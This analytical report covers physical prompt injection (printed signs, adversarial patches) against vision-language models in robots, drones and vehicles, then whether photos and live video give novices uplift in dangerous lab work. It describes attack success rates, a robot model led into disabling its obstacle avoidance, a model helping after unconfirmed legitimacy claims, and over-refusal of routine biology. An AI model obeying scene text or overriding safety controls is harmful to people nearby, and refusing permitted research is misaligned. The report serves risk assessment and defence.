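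In a separate simulation of whole flights, the drone always chose the clear roof over one strewn with debris. When the debris had a sign reading "Safe to land" on it, the drone went to that roof in 92% of runs.

The wording mattered more than the colours, but plain signs often failed. In the landing test, well-chosen words in black and white worked on GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with about 73% once the team had optimised the colours too. For the police car, plain signs worked nearly as well as optimised ones. An attacker with a plain handwritten sign could therefore succeed at some tasks but not others.

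The team also printed signs and showed them to a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to go ahead in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with one at the side. The InternVL rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. One GPT-4o answer mentioned a possible collision but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. These are rates of wrong commands, not collisions, because the researchers scored responses to photographs taken by the car's camera in varied lighting.

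Distance matters a lot. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed paper bags, books and posters with printed instructions in front of a ground vehicle with a camera. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each of which chose the vehicle's next move. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained the attacker's word, which is reasonable here because the model had to choose from a short list of moves.

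| Distance to the sign | Mean success rate | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 93% | 81% to 99% |
| 2 metres | 90% | 67% to 98% |
| 3 metres | 77% | 50% to 89% |
| 4 metres | 60% | 36% to 71% |
| 5 metres | 23% | 5% to 36% |

A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers five metres in about a third of a second, so a sign this small would usually become readable too late. A bigger sign would work from further away but would be easier for people to notice.

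Darkness gave less protection, with success rates of 55% to 97% at night. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, the attack succeeded only 3% to 31% of the time, although Ling and colleagues call it highly robust to viewing angle. An attacker would therefore do best against a slow machine that approaches the sign head-on.

Robot arms are easier targets in this respect because they work close to objects. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They photographed the table and asked three models for a plan, but did not move the arm. The notes produced the attacker's chosen result in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

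Ordinary-looking labels such as "Common drop zone" never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Gemini was more vulnerable when the robot was given a full sorting rule, apparently because the note could then replace that rule. Qwen seemed safer mainly because it ignored the notes. When its explanation mentioned a note, it followed the note, so a larger or brighter note might work better.

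Three simple defences greatly reduced these attacks. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut success by 75% to 100%, depending on the model, and having it check its plan in a separate call cut success by 85% to 100%. Covering all the text in the photograph stopped every attack, but a robot that sorts medicines has to read labels. The tests also didn't let attackers adapt to the defences, as the AdaptiveVPI tests on web agents did. The models in all three studies are old by late 2026 standards, so the attack success rates may overstate the danger to machines that use newer models.

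### Patches against models that produce movements directly

In the studies of signs, the model chose an action in words and other software had to carry it out. A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself:

$$(a_t, \ldots, a_{t+k}) = \pi(I_t, \ell)$$

The model $\pi$ takes the camera image $I_t$ and an instruction $\ell$, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces the next few movements $a_t$ to $a_{t+k}$. Each might set how far the arm moves and whether the gripper closes. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. A small early error can grow, because the next picture shows the arm in the wrong place. The model may also produce no written plan for a safety system to check.

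Earlier attacks on these models assumed that the attacker could see the robot's entire run in advance. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only a short opening part of the run. Their method uses the model's attention (how heavily it weighs each part of the image) to find where a patch would have the most effect. It then optimises one fixed pattern to stop the model from matching the instruction to the right object and to make the arm's path more curved. The patch significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots. Needing only the opening part makes the threat more realistic, since a visitor might see a robot start work but would rarely have recordings of whole runs.

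*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites other attacks with very large effects: patches that reduced task success to zero, optimised surface textures that caused failure rates of up to 96.7%, and an attack that made robots freeze. But a robot that fails to pick up a cup usually hurts nobody. To cause a particular injury, the attacker has to control the robot's movement as well as disrupt it.

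*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attempts the harder task of steering a robot towards a chosen action, using a patch meant to work whenever it is in view. The attacker needs either the model's gradients or a way to send it many pictures and record the movements it produces. They could get this access if the robot runs on an open-weight model, or perhaps by buying the same robot. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) aim for patches that work across several models, which would remove much of the need for such access, but images optimised against one model have rarely worked well on unrelated ones.

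*FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella with a pattern optimised to draw in drones that follow a person by camera. It worked on three commercial drones, none of which reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests. A pattern optimised on a different tracking model failed on the commercial drones, so the choice of model mattered. A drone within reach is easier to catch or knock down, so the umbrella is useful for escaping surveillance but not for hurting many people.

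### Whether these attacks deserve priority

One reason to prioritize attacks on robots and vehicles is that a pedestrian who wants to control a passing car can't do it by switching to a different AI model, just as someone attacking a stranger's web agent can't. Another is that a collision can't be undone, whereas a company can often restore a deleted file.

Machines in public places also can't ignore all written instructions. Burbano and colleagues point out that driverless cars have to understand the signs people use to direct traffic at roadworks. They argue that a machine should instead check whether an instruction makes sense given its situation and task.

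But a stranger at the roadside can use cruder methods, such as knocking over the stop sign in Gilmer's example, which also work on cars with human drivers. A deceptive sign adds risk mainly if it is more reliable, harder to notice or harder to trace than these methods. Burbano and colleagues suggest a removable display that shows the message only briefly, which would leave little evidence. Someone still has to go to the scene and risk being seen.

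Many machines also have a separate safety controller, such as an emergency brake that responds to radar. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, notes that a car may miss a covered stop sign but still sense crossing traffic and brake. He also writes that a written sign can get an AI past such safeguards. The CHAI tests don't establish this, because they measured the model's decisions, not whether an independent brake would have engaged. Ling and colleagues write that current models are often too slow for safety-critical driving decisions, so carmakers use them mostly in supporting roles.

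If a sign fools the model 90% of the time and the brake prevents 95% of the resulting collisions, 4.5% of attempts end in a crash. But the brake has to be outside the model's control. On the Go2, Robey's team got the language model to switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, whereas the Jackal's planner couldn't bypass its lower-level controls. A controller that only prevents collisions also won't prevent harm done through normal movements, such as a robot arm putting the wrong medicine in a box.

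A single hijacked robot or car can kill people, which is serious misuse, but it can usually harm only those nearby. A heavy lorry in a crowd or a robot handling dangerous chemicals could do much more damage. Those machines should have stricter limits on what the model may do, whether or not anyone attacks them with a sign.

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone outside research causing harm by showing a deceptive sign or patch to a robot or vehicle. The known cases are experiments and demonstrations. This is modest evidence that the threat is still small, partly because few machines yet let these models control their movements. An attack on a driverless car would also be easier to discover than a hijacked online purchase, because serious crashes are investigated and the car's camera footage can be checked for a strange sign.

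### When one weakness affects a whole fleet

The limit on harm per event matters less if the same attack can reach many machines. The expected number of dangerous events is

$$E = N \times s \times (1-g)$$

where $N$ is the number of machines that meet the attack, $s$ is the chance that it fools the model, and $g$ is the chance that a safety controller stops the result. Suppose that 200 driverless cars pass a sign before someone removes it, the sign fools half of them, and their brakes prevent 95% of the collisions. The expected number of crashes is 200 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 5. In practice the operator would probably notice the first crash and stop the other cars.

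Cars in a fleet often run the same software, so a sign that fools one may fool them all. If someone published the design, people could print copies in many cities, but someone would still have to put up each copy. An attacker could avoid this by putting an image where many machines would see it, such as in a television advert shown in homes with robots or on the label of a popular product, though no such attack is known. The number of machines exposed would then depend on how many of these households saw the advert or bought the product.

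Attackers can also reach many robots through ordinary software flaws, without showing them anything. ZME Science's *Cybersecurity Experts Say These Humanoid Robots Secretly Send Data to China* describes UniPwn, a Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree robot dogs and humanoids. The flaw gave attackers complete control of a robot. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers, said that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help.

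A year later, similar problems turned up in a newer version of the software. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), the security researcher Olivier Laflamme found two ways to take over the computer that runs a Unitree humanoid's motors, camera and speaker. He reproduced the flaws on four robots and showed that one robot could attack another automatically, though he tested this attack on only two robots in the same room. In July 2026 Unitree fixed a fault in its online service that had made one of the attacks easier. It had prepared patches for most of the other problems, but in September it was unclear whether owners could install them.

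These flaws let an attacker bypass the model and send commands directly to the motors, so a robot that resisted every deceptive sign would be just as exposed to them. An attack can spread over Bluetooth only between robots that are close together, as they might be in a warehouse. A fleet operator can reduce the danger from both kinds of attack by giving each robot a separate controller that limits its speed and force and that neither the model nor the robot's main computer can override.

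## Photographs and live video as help with weapons work

Someone trying to make a biological weapon may get better help by sending a model an honest photograph of work that has failed.

Biosecurity researchers call the benefit of such help uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with AI over what they can do without it. If $P$ is the chance that a person completes a task, then

$$U = P(\text{with AI}) - P(\text{without AI})$$

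The part that comes from pictures is

$$U_{pictures} = P(\text{typing and pictures}) - P(\text{typing only})$$

Suppose that 5% of beginners complete a hard laboratory task with only books and the web, 12% with a chatbot they can type to, and 20% if they can also send it photographs. The total uplift is 15 percentage points, 8 of which come from the photographs. Only trials with people can replace these hypothetical numbers with real ones. Most published tests measure whether a model answers questions about laboratory pictures correctly, which is easier to test.

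### Why written instructions may not be enough

Laboratory work, like baking, depends partly on tacit knowledge that is hard to write down. A good baker can feel when pastry has had enough water, but someone writing the recipe can only put "until it comes together".

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that a lack of such skill has limited biological weapons programmes more than a lack of information. On her account, a programme could have money, materials and written instructions and still fail, because the know-how belonged to experienced teams and was hard to pass on in writing. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson have also argued that tacit knowledge matters when states assess the threat from biological weapons.

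Trained scientists in legitimate laboratories also struggle to repeat each other's work from written methods. *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) reports that critical steps in cell engineering often exist only in people's memories, and that small differences in timing or handling can change the result a lot. A beginner working from a downloaded method should expect to struggle more than a trained scientist.

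The reply to this argument is that a teacher can pass on what a textbook can't, by demonstrating, watching the learner try, and correcting mistakes. Online videos already offer demonstrations, but a model that accepts photographs or live video can also examine the learner's failed attempt remotely. AISI similarly notes that non-experts may struggle to follow a written protocol at the bench and that a model able to interpret images could help them.

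The strength of this reply depends on how much of the skill is visible. A camera can pick up a cloudy liquid or a wrong label, but not how hard a hand is pressing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument was also partly about organisation, such as whether a team stays together and shares what it learns. Remote feedback can help with technique, but it does little for a badly run group.

### Why typing is a poor substitute for a photograph

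A beginner looks into a dish and types, "There are spots on it." An expert would want to know the spots' size, colour, edges and spacing, but the beginner doesn't know that these matter. A decent photograph records them all. Anyone who could describe the spots adequately in writing would already have most of the knowledge needed for a diagnosis.

The model can recover some of the missing information by asking questions. If there are 32 equally likely explanations for the spots, it needs at least five yes-or-no questions to narrow them down to one. If the beginner answers each question correctly 80% of the time, all five answers will be right only about a third of the time. With a photograph, the model can skip the questions if it reads the picture well.

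Photographs like this are the main exception to the argument that text makes image attacks redundant. But if a closed model refuses to help, the user can give the same photograph to an open-weight model, so the closed model's help adds risk only to the extent that it interprets laboratory photographs better than the open-weight model does.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known measure of this ability is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk. Its 322 questions are about practical virology, especially experiments that have gone wrong. They cover methods with both legitimate and harmful uses but leave out openly hazardous material. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, many questions combine text with images and rely on tacit knowledge, and their writers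 tried to avoid questions whose answers are online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

That score is low partly because the marking is strict. Each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no wrong one. Ticking statements at random would give the right answer one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

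The format also affects comparisons between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI reported 59% for both o1 and o3 when the models had to pick a single answer. Under SecureBio's stricter format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an improvement that didn't show up in the easier format.

In April 2026 SecureBio ran the test on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test, although experts often answered only some of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore all the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the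 highest score, 57.4% for that model, and 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

By July 2026 SecureBio had revised the test to 279 questions, of which 172 require images. The other 107 help show how much the images matter, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 13 open-weight models did on them.

| Who took the test | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Full test, own specialities | 22.1% |
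| GPT-5.5, pre-release | Full test | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full test | About 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Test with images | 57.4% |
| Experts | Text only | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2, the best open model | Text only | 56.4% |
| Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Text only | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | Text only | 50.5% |

The two halves of the table cover different models and different versions of the test, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of the images. But the mix of text and image questions limits what GPT-5.5 could have scored on the image questions. A model that got every text question right and every image question wrong would score only 38% on the revised test. If the older version had a similar mix, GPT-5.5 must have answered at least 22% of the image questions correctly to reach 52%. If it also did about as well as GLM-5.2 on the text questions, it got about 49% of the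 image questions right.

On that estimate, GPT-5.5 did nearly as well on questions with images as on questions without them, but it may have answered some of the image questions from the text alone. Running the same model on the 172 image questions with and without the images would show how much the images improve its score.

A little evidence comes from outside the test. SecureBio's scientists showed GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, which it is very unlikely to have memorised, and it interpreted both correctly.

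A high VCT score doesn't establish that a model provides uplift. The VCT is better described as a test of knowledge that experts rarely write down. SecureBio calls it its "flagship tacit knowledge benchmark", but a written question can test only the part of a skill that someone has put into words. The question writers also knew which details mattered and chose a picture that showed them, while a beginner may photograph the wrong dish in bad light. And the test doesn't measure whether a model's help improves anyone's laboratory work, as Reflection AI cautions about its own results.

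The best of these open models scored more than twice as high as the experts on the text-only test, so a user who can describe the problem in words already has access to strong advice. The risk from images depends more on how well the same models handle laboratory photographs, which a text-only test does not measure.

### AISI's questions from a beginner's point of view

AISI built its picture tests around problems a novice would meet while following a protocol. Each question pairs an image with text that imitates a novice asking for help, for instance with possible contamination or an instrument reading that makes no sense. These tests are closer to the workbench case than the VCT is, because their wording doesn't assume the user knows what to look for.

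For a long time, the models' answers were far worse than advice from a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. In mid-2025, models beat AISI's experts for the first time. The experts had scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks. AISI ran each model 20 times per task.

AISI's report also has a more striking number, that the best systems are up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting. That number comes from a separate set of written questions, without pictures. It is a relative gain:

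$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{model's score} - \text{experts' score}}{\text{experts' score}}$$

The experts scored 44% on the written biology questions, so a gain of nearly 90% means the model scored a little under 84%. The model can't have made the same gain on every picture task, because experts scored 64% on one of them and the same gain there would put the model above 120%.

The picture results therefore support only the claim that by mid-2025 the best models gave better answers than experts to at least some questions about laboratory images. AISI's data stop at models released by October 2025, and newer ones have probably improved on this. The comparison may overstate the models' advantage, because a test like this gives experts only one image and a few lines of text, whereas in a real laboratory they could pick up the dish, tilt it and ask what the user did yesterday.

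### Assistants that watch through glasses

LabOS, a system from Stanford and Princeton, is meant to catch mistakes as they happen, whereas a photograph captures one moment, usually after the mistake. The user wears smart glasses that weigh less than 85 grams and stream video to a server in clips of about 5 to 10 seconds. A multimodal model examines the clips at four frames per second and compares them with the written protocol. The glasses then display or speak the next step or a warning.

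The model can recognise which step the user has reached and detect a breach of sterile technique or a waiting time that differs from the protocol. Because it works on clips, its warnings should be more useful for errors that last a while than for a slip that lasts a second. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a warning that flashes as the wearer reaches for the wrong tube. That warning would come in time only if the wearer reached slowly or the system ran faster than the paper describes.

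To test how well models follow laboratory work, Cong and colleagues collected more than 200 videos from seven researchers, mostly 2 to 10 minutes long. Five experts marked the steps and mistakes in each. The team then asked four existing models either to write out the procedure or to find the errors, and scored the answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at writing out the procedure, at 2.86. Leading models such as Gemini and GPT-4o scored only about 2 at finding errors.

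In 2025, general models that could interpret many laboratory photographs were still poor at following a person's hands. Training on laboratory videos helped a great deal. The team further trained Qwen-VL, an open-weight model, on its own recordings and two other collections, and the largest version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy on videos held back from training. But the test was small. It used a tenth of the data, which would be only about 20 of the team's own videos, and some of the same people and rooms may have appeared in training.

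The trials on real experiments were even smaller. Two researchers wore the glasses during stem-cell work. In another project, LabOS recorded experts altering cells to produce more of a certain protein, then guided junior scientists through the same work. The junior scientists reached an efficiency of over 80%. Le Cong, who co-leads the project, told Scientific American that after a week of training with LabOS, their results were identical to the experts'.

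Cong and colleagues report no comparison group of junior scientists who did the same work without the glasses, so a week of practice could account for some or all of the success. The learners were also scientists in a well-equipped laboratory, which is much easier than starting in a garage. Kourosh Darvish, a robotics researcher at the University of Toronto who wasn't involved, called the direction promising but said the field needs common standards for validating such systems. Stanford's *Multi-modal AI Laboratory Intelligence Platform for Experiment Capture, Analysis, And Automation* is more restrained than the press coverage and lists the technology as a laboratory prototype.

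LabOS works best when it has a correct procedure to compare the video with, and in the protein project that procedure came from watching experts. This makes misuse less worrying, because someone working on a weapon would rarely have an expert to record, though many of the basic techniques are the same as in ordinary research. But the team built its model on open weights, so a group with the right videos and enough computing power could build something similar that no AI company monitors.

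### Why the picture alone can't settle the purpose

An incubator in a vaccine laboratory looks like an incubator anywhere else. A model that recognised every object on a bench perfectly could still have no idea what the work was for, so a safety classifier has to take account of the conversation and the answer as well. (Whether today's classifiers receive the images at all is a separate problem.)

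Probability theory shows how little an ordinary picture contributes. For each piece of evidence, let $L$ be how many times more often it turns up in weapons work than in honest work. If the pieces are independent,

$$\text{odds of weapons work} = \text{starting odds} \times L_{picture} \times L_{conversation} \times L_{answer}$$

Suppose that one laboratory photograph in 100,000 comes from weapons work. The picture shows common equipment, so $L_{picture}$ is 1 and the odds don't change. The conversation contains hints that are 50 times as common in weapons work as in honest work, and the advice requested is 20 times as common. Together, these raise the odds to 1,000 to 100,000, or 1 to 100. A classifier that blocked every case like this would block about 100 honest people for each dangerous one.

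A careful user can also avoid hinting at their purpose. Without those hints, $L_{conversation}$ falls to 1 and the odds drop to 1 in 5,000. The answer may not reveal the purpose either, since "that culture is contaminated, start again" is good advice for both a student and a terrorist.

Being strict about the whole subject blocks a lot of legitimate work. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of a test on methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. On a test about especially worrying human pathogens, refusal rates varied widely, from over 90% for Claude Opus 4 to 35% for GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint with filters off.

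A model may question whether a request is legitimate and still help with it. In SecureBio's conversations with early versions of GPT-5.5, a model wrote, "I can help with that if your goal is legitimate", and then continued as though the user had confirmed that it was. Some of its refusals also contained part of the answer. With its safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of SecureBio's high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. A photograph of ordinary glassware with a vague question would probably be harder to classify than either kind of prompt.

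Developers are working on judging intent from context. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which no single message reveals a harmful purpose but the whole exchange does. Those tests concern self-harm and violence, where people often reveal their intent by describing their feelings or plans. Someone asking why a culture died has less reason to mention either. OpenAI also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, which should make it harder to ask about one photograph at a time in fresh chats. For users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, OpenAI says Astra can refuse more of the requests that have both good and bad uses.

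xAI reports that Grok 4.6 looks through the files in a task and often finds that they don't match the stated purpose, even when the filenames disguise them. This is xAI's own account of its model. A single photograph offers fewer such contradictions than a folder of files, because the user chooses what is in the frame.

Live video gives a safeguard more evidence than a photograph does, because over an hour the camera may pass a label, a page of notes or a second piece of equipment that changes how the scene should be interpreted. But an hour of video at four frames per second is 14,400 frames, so checking it thoroughly would be expensive, and would also record a great deal about honest users and their colleagues. A user who wants to hide this context can keep the camera on one dish or switch to still photographs.

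A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by finding out who is asking. According to R&D World, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share weights, but the service for general users passes flagged questions about life-science research to another model, Opus 5. Selected American organisations can get Mythos through an invitation-only verification programme. This lets a vetted virologist ask about a failed culture without first having to get past a classifier. The arrangement is harder on honest researchers outside those organisations, whose photographs may look the same as the virologist's.

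## What laboratory trials show about hands-on help

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, announced an experiment close to the workbench case. Experts and beginners would do standard laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, a model that could take in live video and speech. The tasks would be safe but require some of the same skills as dangerous work.

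OpenAI's earlier tests found that GPT-4 gave mild uplift, but they covered only written tasks, without pictures or speech (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). OpenAI (2024) wanted to go further because doing a laboratory step with real samples is much harder than describing it, and because a beginner could now point a camera at unfamiliar equipment.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that early volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video, audio and text, though the main study ultimately tested neither video nor speech. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly used the written instructions instead. Some disliked its voice or its frequent questions, and some struggled to give the camera a good view of their work. The model also often told volunteers to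 press a red button on a machine that had none.

The team therefore switched to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and participants typed their questions. This seemed to fix the red-button problem, although participants complained that they had to sift through o1's long answers. Since the team had changed both the model and the interface, the improvement could have come from either. The live-video interface was also less polished than OpenAI's public products, and participants got little guidance on using it. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision, video and voice to be essential to the kind of assistant that would help low-skilled people most. The early failure is a poor guide to what live video can do in late 2026, because it involved only one immature system.

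Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience took part in the main study. Five could use o1 and the internet, and the other five only the internet. Each had about three days to put a gene into ordinary laboratory bacteria and get them to make a protein related to insulin. On the first attempt, 3 of the 5 with o1 finished, compared with 1 of the 5 without it.

With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in o1's favour about 26% of the time. One of the three finishers with o1 failed the final test for the protein, leaving two confirmed successes with o1 and one in the internet group. Chance would produce that half the time. Participants got a second attempt, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. It describes one more success in the internet group, which would make two, and then gives a total of three.

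Laboratory staff also helped anyone who got stuck. This suited a pilot because the team wanted to see people try every stage, but it probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The paper claims only that its results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's newsletter item *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) goes further, saying the findings show ways that AI can raise beginners' skills.

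The pilot is more useful for its observations. Beginners with AI got confused when they had to apply general advice to a particular machine. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. This might slow down someone trying to cause harm, but it would also stop a student from getting help with a centrifuge.

### The Active Site trial

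Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a far larger trial between June and August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

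The participants attempted five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. These were the core because someone making a virus from its genetic sequence would need similar skills. Participants got a goal for each task but no method, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

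The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all without safety classifiers. The trial therefore measured what the models could do for someone the classifiers didn't stop.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning, or assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
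| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance. Four people with models finished, and five without. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead.

The trial had too few successes to detect moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can do without AI, because that leaves plenty of room for improvement. Active Site's core sequence met that standard, but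 hardly anyone could finish it with AI either.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand. They estimated that models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 10% of beginners could do a task without AI, about 14% could do it with a model, or about 26% at the top of the interval. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 times (interval 0.69 to 2.35). These results are consistent with no benefit or a worthwhile one, but they make a fourfold improvement unlikely.

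Cell culture showed the clearest benefit. People with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without. People with models also got further through the other tasks, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the steps within a task aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up at each later step.

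Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. At least 5% of each group succeeded at both cloning and virus production, compared with the 2% to 3% expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. So a few people did well across tasks, with or without a model. A trial of average beginners can't establish how much a model would help the most able ones, who are the most likely to finish a dangerous project.

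### Photographs and YouTube

Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in using models, including their image tools. In the group with models, 60% of people uploaded at least one image. Those who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, where 1 would mean no relationship; 95% interval 0.59 to 1.52).

This is weak evidence that photographs don't help, because participants decided for themselves when to send one. In a hypothetical example, half of the participants have no trouble with their cells, send no photographs, and succeed 70% of the time. The other half find something wrong and photograph it, and the model's advice on the photographs raises their success rate from 45% to 70%. The two groups then have the same success rate, even though the photographs helped. Photographs could also look more useful than they are, if the keenest participants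 sent the most and would have done well anyway.

Comparing the two randomly assigned groups gives a better clue, because the difference between them includes any benefit from photographs. In cell culture, where people judge by eye whether the cells are healthy, that difference was 13.5 percentage points. If typed advice did no harm and the entire gain came from the 60% who uploaded images, those people gained about 22 points on average. The 13.5-point estimate is uncertain, and the true difference could be zero or twice as large. Even so, these results make it unlikely that photographs turned most beginners into competent technicians in 2025.

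Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models combined may still have helped more than YouTube, because people who used several may have divided the credit among them. During the trial, people without access to the models became more convinced that one would have helped, while people with access became less convinced that one had.

Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach sterile technique and what healthy cells look like better than written conversation. They think augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what the user sees, might be a better way to teach these skills. Smart glasses such as LabOS's are designed for this, but nobody in the Active Site trial used glasses or live video, so the trial did not test the idea.

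Both groups could use YouTube, which was popular with participants, so the trial measured what models add for someone who can already watch free demonstrations of basic technique. A trial that gave the control group only textbooks would probably have found more uplift, but it would have been less relevant to the marginal risk from misusers with an internet connection.

### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

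Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenge the view that, in the trial's cloning task, the models gave good advice and the beginners lacked the skill to follow it. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks.

Before cloning at the bench, participants had to work out at a computer which materials to combine and how. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had requested extra materials, and some then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied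 by the original count.

The researchers also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly worded questions better. If a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished, which is 32% of the group and twice the actual rate. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who got the plan right in 2025 may also have been better at the hands-on work. The researchers reanalysed an old trial and tested newer models on parts of it, so no new beginners did the lab work.

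*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports that leading models still don't reliably produce a complete cloning plan. The failed plans usually look complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knows the subject would spot the errors, so a beginner may waste weeks on a bad plan. This finding is compatible with the reanalysis, since a model can choose correctly from a short list of materials and still fail to plan a whole experiment.

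If wrong plans caused much of the difficulty, better models could give substantial uplift through text alone. A photograph can help a person find out why a step failed, but if the experiment started with the wrong materials, the photograph can help only if the model recognises the planning mistake.

### Larger gains on written and computer tasks

Models have helped beginners much more on tasks that end with a written answer or a file. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The participants worked on problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, some with models and others with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

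People's accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure is 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 seems to be one too. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%.

AISI found a similar gain when it asked non-experts to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher for people with leading models than for people with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI doesn't give the underlying success rates in its trends report, so it's unclear how much the success rate rose. If 5% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, about 20% of the group with models did, but if 50% of the internet group did,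 the figure with models was about 82%.

The contrast with the Active Site trial probably arises because a person can pass on a model's written answer unchanged, whereas somebody at a laboratory bench still has to do the work. On most of Zhang's tasks that had a comparison, the best model working alone outscored beginners using models, so the beginners often added little or got in the way. The age of the models doesn't explain the contrast, because Zhang's participants also used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

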